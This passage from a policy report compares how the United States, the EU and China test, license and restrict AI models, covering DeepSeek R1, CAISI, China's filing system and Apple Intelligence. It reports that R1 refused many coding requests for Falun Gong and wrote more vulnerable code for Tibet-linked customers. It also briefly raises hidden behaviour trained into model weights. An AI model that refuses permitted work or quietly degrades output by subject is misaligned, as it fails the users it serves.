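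CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote vulnerable code more often for a customer in Tibet, but this result could be due to chance. CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks in 121 versions, with different customers and circumstances, and ran each combination five times. The Tibet result therefore rests on 250 answers, of which about 68 were seriously vulnerable. If R1's normal rate is 19 per cent, chance would produce a result that high about once in a thousand tries. But with 121 versions, roughly one study in eight would contain at least one such result by chance.

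The finding is stronger than this calculation suggests, because CrowdStrike saw similar rises for other subjects that are sensitive in China. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, which chance cannot explain. The effect need not be deliberate, because training a model to avoid certain subjects may make it worse at tasks that mention them.

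### The testers' motives

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. When CAISI released the DeepSeek study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's orders to study Chinese models come from President Trump's AI Action Plan. Readers may reasonably suspect that CAISI looks harder for faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

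Chinese commentators share that suspicion about American assessments in general. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The introduction to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), called such warnings a way to lobby the American government to suppress China. A 72-hour deadline would limit testing. CAISI took 22 days to report on GLM-5.2, and its seven-day assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

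CAISI's published results sometimes favour Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but seven months later it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and Britain's institute joined it in testing Kimi K3. Because the models' weights are public, a Chinese university could repeat the published tests and check for errors. Tests that use private questions are harder to check, but keeping the questions private stops developers from training on the answers.

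### What a bad result can trigger

A bad result from CAISI has no automatic legal effect. CAISI cannot fine a developer or take a model off the market, and no American law requires a model to pass CAISI's tests. Other officials can use its findings as evidence for a FASCSA order or an ICTS decision, but the order against DeepSeek relied on a study of its iPhone app. Customers may react sooner, since a bank, for example, can refuse a model over a published score without any legal procedure.

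In the EU, a test result can start a formal process. A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can send it a "qualified alert" if a model appears to pose a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model and, if its concerns prove serious, demand changes or withdrawal. It could start from CAISI's results but would have to reach its own conclusion, which the developer could challenge in the EU's courts.

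A model with published weights is easy to test, but withdrawing it has almost no effect because existing copies stay in use. If a closed model runs on servers in China, an order against the app could have more effect, but testers would see only what its operator chose to send them, and the developer could change the model the day after the test.

American models face some of the same tests. CAISI publishes their scores next to the Chinese ones, and the American models often prove more capable of harm. On the test of how well models build attacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21. CAISI also tests some American models before release under voluntary agreements, but it gives much of what it finds to the developers without publishing it. It scores models, including GPT-5, on their agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, but has no equivalent test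 for agreement with Washington.

The AI Act sets the same duties for all developers of models of the same size, including OpenAI and Moonshot. But the Commission can press OpenAI much harder to comply, so the Act may burden companies that obey it more than those that stay out of the EU. Similarly, the licence requirement that Washington imposed in June 2026 applied to Anthropic, while the weights of Chinese models stayed available for download.

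## How China licenses foreign AI and answers foreign bans

China requires companies to get state approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, whereas DeepSeek reached users in Italy and the United States before any official there had examined it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Beijing rarely has to ban one and has little to ban in return when another country acts against a Chinese model.

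### What the 2023 measures cover

Seven Chinese central government agencies jointly issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

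Providers are legally responsible for their models' output. Their services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors can also require providers to explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. Italy's Garante requested much the same information from DeepSeek, but DeepSeek did not provide it.

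The measures belong to a larger body of rules, which the law firm Han Kun (2026) traces from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to rules issued in 2026 on chatbots that imitate people.

### How a company gets approval

Under Article 17, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Almost any popular chatbot fits this description. A guide for companies from Guangzhou's city government distinguishes the filing of the model from a separate filing of the algorithm. The process works roughly as follows:

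1. The company tests its own model. Guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.
2. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which passes the application to the national office.
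3. If the national office accepts it, it publishes the service's name and filing number.
4. The company files its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service, with a report on its own assessment of the algorithm's safety.

A company whose product calls a model that already has a filing needs only a simpler registration. Despite its name, the model filing works as a licence because the regulator can withhold a filing number. By 30 June 2026 the regulator had accepted 988 services for filing and registered 598 others, according to the Chinese news site NetEase. The regulator also pursues companies that skip the process. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included unfiled services, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products.

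### Services from abroad

If a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, under Article 20 the CAC asks other agencies to take "technical measures" against it. The law firm Ashurst expects this to mean restricting or blocking access. China could already do this with the Great Firewall, which filters traffic on the country's international internet connections. The firewall blocks ChatGPT and has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store two weeks before the rules took effect.

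Ashurst also found it unclear whether "the public" includes business customers. In 2024 Microsoft was still selling OpenAI's models to companies in China from data centres outside the country.

Foreign companies that want to serve Chinese consumers lawfully usually need a local partner. The measures make foreign investment in AI services subject to China's general limits on foreign ownership. Foreign cloud companies already work through local operators, such as the Chinese company 21Vianet, which runs Microsoft's cloud in China. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies without a local partner would face a "difficult and long process". The law firm Covington (2023) called a separate service for Chinese users the "in China for China" model and expected China's data-export rules to make it harder to use Chinese data for training abroad.

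American companies also block Chinese users. OpenAI has never supported ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from the country. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate, because Chinese law could force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Western officials give the same reason for distrusting DeepSeek.

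China's licensing is therefore only part of the reason its public has no lawful access to ChatGPT. OpenAI would still refuse Chinese users if Beijing stopped blocking the service. OpenAI has not applied for a filing, so its case does not show whether the regulator would accept a leading American chatbot.

### Apple's iCloud data and AI features

Apple has twice changed its products to comply with Chinese rules. After the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, Apple handed operation of its iCloud storage service for mainland users to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, on 28 February 2018. Apple also moved the encryption keys to China, so Chinese authorities could use Chinese legal procedures to seek data that they previously had to seek through American courts.

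Apple said it kept control of the encryption keys and had built no back doors. In 2021 The New York Times reported that Apple had made the Guizhou company the legal owner of the data, which got around an American law against giving such data to Chinese police. The documents the newspaper reviewed did not show that the government had obtained anyone's data. Unlike TikTok's Project Clover, which moved data away from the government that Europeans were worried about, Apple's arrangement gave the Chinese government an easier legal route to its own citizens' data.

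The second case is Apple Intelligence, the AI features Apple announced in June 2024 and first released in the United States that October. Apple needed a Chinese model for some of them. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had chosen his company after talking to several others. American officials objected too. In May The New York Times reported that the White House and members of Congress were questioning Apple about the deal.

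Apple's AI features appeared on some mainland iPhones by mistake on 31 March 2026, and Apple quickly withdrew them, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). The CAC accepted Apple's filing in July, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The regulator cleared seven phone services at once, the first it had approved specifically for smartphones. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) lists the other providers as Samsung and the Chinese phone makers Huawei, Vivo, Oppo, Xiaomi and ZTE.

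Apple then needed permits from the industry ministry to put two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image model Tongyi Wanxiang, on iPhones. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reported in mid-October that the ministry had granted them. Developers began testing the Apple Intelligence features on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). On 2 December, Apple still planned a public release that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

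Under the arrangement, Apple's Siri can pass some questions to Qwen, but it must ask the user before sending a question, document or image. Alibaba has promised not to train its models on these requests, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). The first release leaves out the more advanced Siri that Apple announced in June (Constantin, 2026, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*).

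The case shows that an American company can get a filing for its own service in China. But iPhone users there will have waited more than two years longer than Americans for the first features, and Apple has never published a full explanation of the delay.

### Do foreign open weights need a filing?

China's filing duty applies to services offered to the public, so whether a foreign model must be filed depends on how someone uses its weights. A foreign developer that publishes a model abroad does not have to file it in China. A Chinese bank can download Meta's Llama and use it internally without filing, because it isn't offering the model to the public. Zou and Zhang, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, also describe the measures as aimed at the risks of public-facing services.

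A Chinese company that built a public chatbot on Llama would have to file the chatbot and answer for its output. The company could use the simpler registration only if Llama itself had a filing. Under the standards committee's stricter 2024 guidance, providers were to use another company's foundation model only if that model already had a filing. A national standard replaced the guidance as the main reference in November 2025, so the restriction may no longer apply in that form. The measures themselves require only that foundation models come from lawful sources.

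China thus regulates open weights when someone uses them to offer a public service. This boundary is clearer than "developed using DeepSeek implementations" in the American order, but it leaves internal use almost entirely unregulated. If an American developer had trained hidden behaviour into its weights, the filing system would not protect a Chinese company that ran them privately.

### Foreign models through intermediaries

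China's system gives it strong control over widely used services. Every large chatbot operating openly there has passed the regulator's political tests, and Chinese developers have served hundreds of millions of users at home without competition from ChatGPT.

The system does not stop determined users. People in China reach American models through VPNs, accounts bought from resellers, and relay services that forward requests from servers abroad. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy used traces of ChatGPT's style, such as its overuse of "delve", to estimate that scientists were using it in about 12.6 per cent of preprints by August 2023. They also estimated that use was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service. Scientists in China have more reason than American scientists to polish their English and may be better than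 most people at getting round blocks, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

Chinese AI developers use American models in this way too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, partly through relay services. Anthropic wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in publicising such figures, but it also holds the account records. In September China's commerce ministry dismissed similar American allegations, calling distillation a common industry practice and accusing Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

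Relays also weaken the data protection that China's laws are meant to provide. The relay's operator can read every prompt before it goes abroad, and a user whose data leaks can hardly complain to a regulator about an illegal service. Law-abiding businesses cannot use relays, so the restrictions affect them more than they do private users, as probably happened during Italy's ChatGPT ban.

### China's tools of retaliation

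Since 2020, China has developed several legal tools to counter foreign sanctions and trade restrictions, some of which apply more readily than others to a ban like the DeepSeek order.

| Tool | What it allows | Fit with the DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list (2020) | Barring foreign companies from trade with China and new investment there | Possible, but it targets companies and the order came from a government |
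| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Freezing assets, refusing visas and banning deals with those behind "discriminatory restrictive measures" | Good |
| Blocking rules (2021) | Ordering people in China not to comply with foreign laws that reach beyond their own territory | Poor, because the order governs American agencies' own systems |
| Reciprocal clauses in the data laws (2021) | Equivalent measures against countries that discriminate against China over data or data technology | Good, but the clauses do not specify the measures |

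The State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules in March 2025 to implement the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The rules added bans on sending data or personal information to a sanctioned party. China could use these bans to cut an American company off from its Chinese customers' records, which would hurt a car maker or a bank far more than having a bank account frozen.

Article 12 of the law also bars anyone from helping to carry out a foreign country's discriminatory measures, and lets the Chinese company harmed by them sue. If an American contractor told its Shanghai subsidiary to stop using DeepSeek so that the contractor could meet its federal contracts, DeepSeek could argue in a Chinese court that the subsidiary was helping to carry out a discriminatory American measure. The subsidiary's best defence would be that it had chosen another supplier for its own reasons, so companies have good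 reason not to put their motives in writing.

Beijing's closest equivalent to an American purchasing ban came on 22 June 2026. It barred 46 American companies from government procurement and put ten on its export control list, according to the South China Morning Post's *China adds 10 US firms to export control list, restricts 46 others* (2026). Tao and Qi (2026), in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*, quote a Chinese expert who called it a response to Washington's blacklisting of Chinese companies, including by the Pentagon. The ten companies on the export control list cannot receive Chinese goods with military uses. They include drone makers, defence contractors and two rare-earth companies, but no AI developers.

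China can also act without announcing a countermeasure. In May 2023 the CAC told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker, after a security review that it described only in general terms.

### The reaction to the DeepSeek order

China had threatened retaliation before it knew about the order. In July 2026, after American officials suggested sanctions over distillation, its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026). In September it promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

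The Chinese government responded to the DeepSeek order on 20 October, the day after the Department of Homeland Security made it public. The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of administrative power, and urged Washington to revoke it. Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) reported that the ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" against any action that "substantively harms China's interests". This condition let the ministry avoid acting if it decided that the order had not done enough harm. The ministry also asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the ministry also objected to separate American sanctions over the alleged theft of trade secrets.

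China has not publicly announced any countermeasure tied to the order. On 9 November it instead extended its suspension of unreliable-entity measures against 11 American companies by two months, as part of a trade agreement, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Apple's launch also stayed on course. In October, China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, but that was the week before the order became public.

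China probably held back for several reasons. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November, ABC News reported, and both governments had a trade agreement to protect. The order also did DeepSeek little harm, since federal agencies were not its main customers. Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, quotes the Chinese analyst Ma Jihua as saying that Washington could keep the models out of federal agencies but not stop their wider adoption. China could not ban ChatGPT in return because it already blocks it, so any retaliation would have had to fall on companies such as Apple, which employ many people in China.

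### Are the two systems equivalent?

Defenders of Western bans say China has little right to complain about a purchasing ban when it keeps American chatbots from its entire population. Chinese officials reply that their rules apply to every provider, while the United States singles out Chinese companies. The filing system partly supports this reply, since Apple and Samsung appeared on the same list as five Chinese competitors. A foreign company can also read the Chinese requirements in advance and try to meet them, whereas DeepSeek can do little about the American government's main objection, that the company is based in China.

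The Chinese system is less neutral than that comparison suggests. The CAC official's remark about local partners shows that a company's nationality affects its chances of approval. The content rules also require loyalty to the Chinese state's political positions, so a foreign provider has to censor its model to comply. The regulator doesn't have to explain long delays, and no foreign AI company is known to have challenged one in court. By contrast, American users and companies sued over the WeChat and TikTok bans in 2020 and won.

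The comparison also depends on which foreign measure is considered. The DeepSeek order resembles China's June procurement ban, and Chinese licensing restricts ordinary users far more than either. India's app bans and the American TikTok law are much closer to Chinese licensing because they take a service away from the public. TikTok's owner could at least sell the app or go to court. India's blocking orders, like the CAC's decisions, came without published reasons.

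Neither country's conduct shows whether the other's restriction is justified. China's block on ChatGPT gives Washington a reason to demand better market access, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek's models are unsafe on a federal server. Parts of the American order rest on weak evidence, but that does not make the CAC's political tests a security measure.
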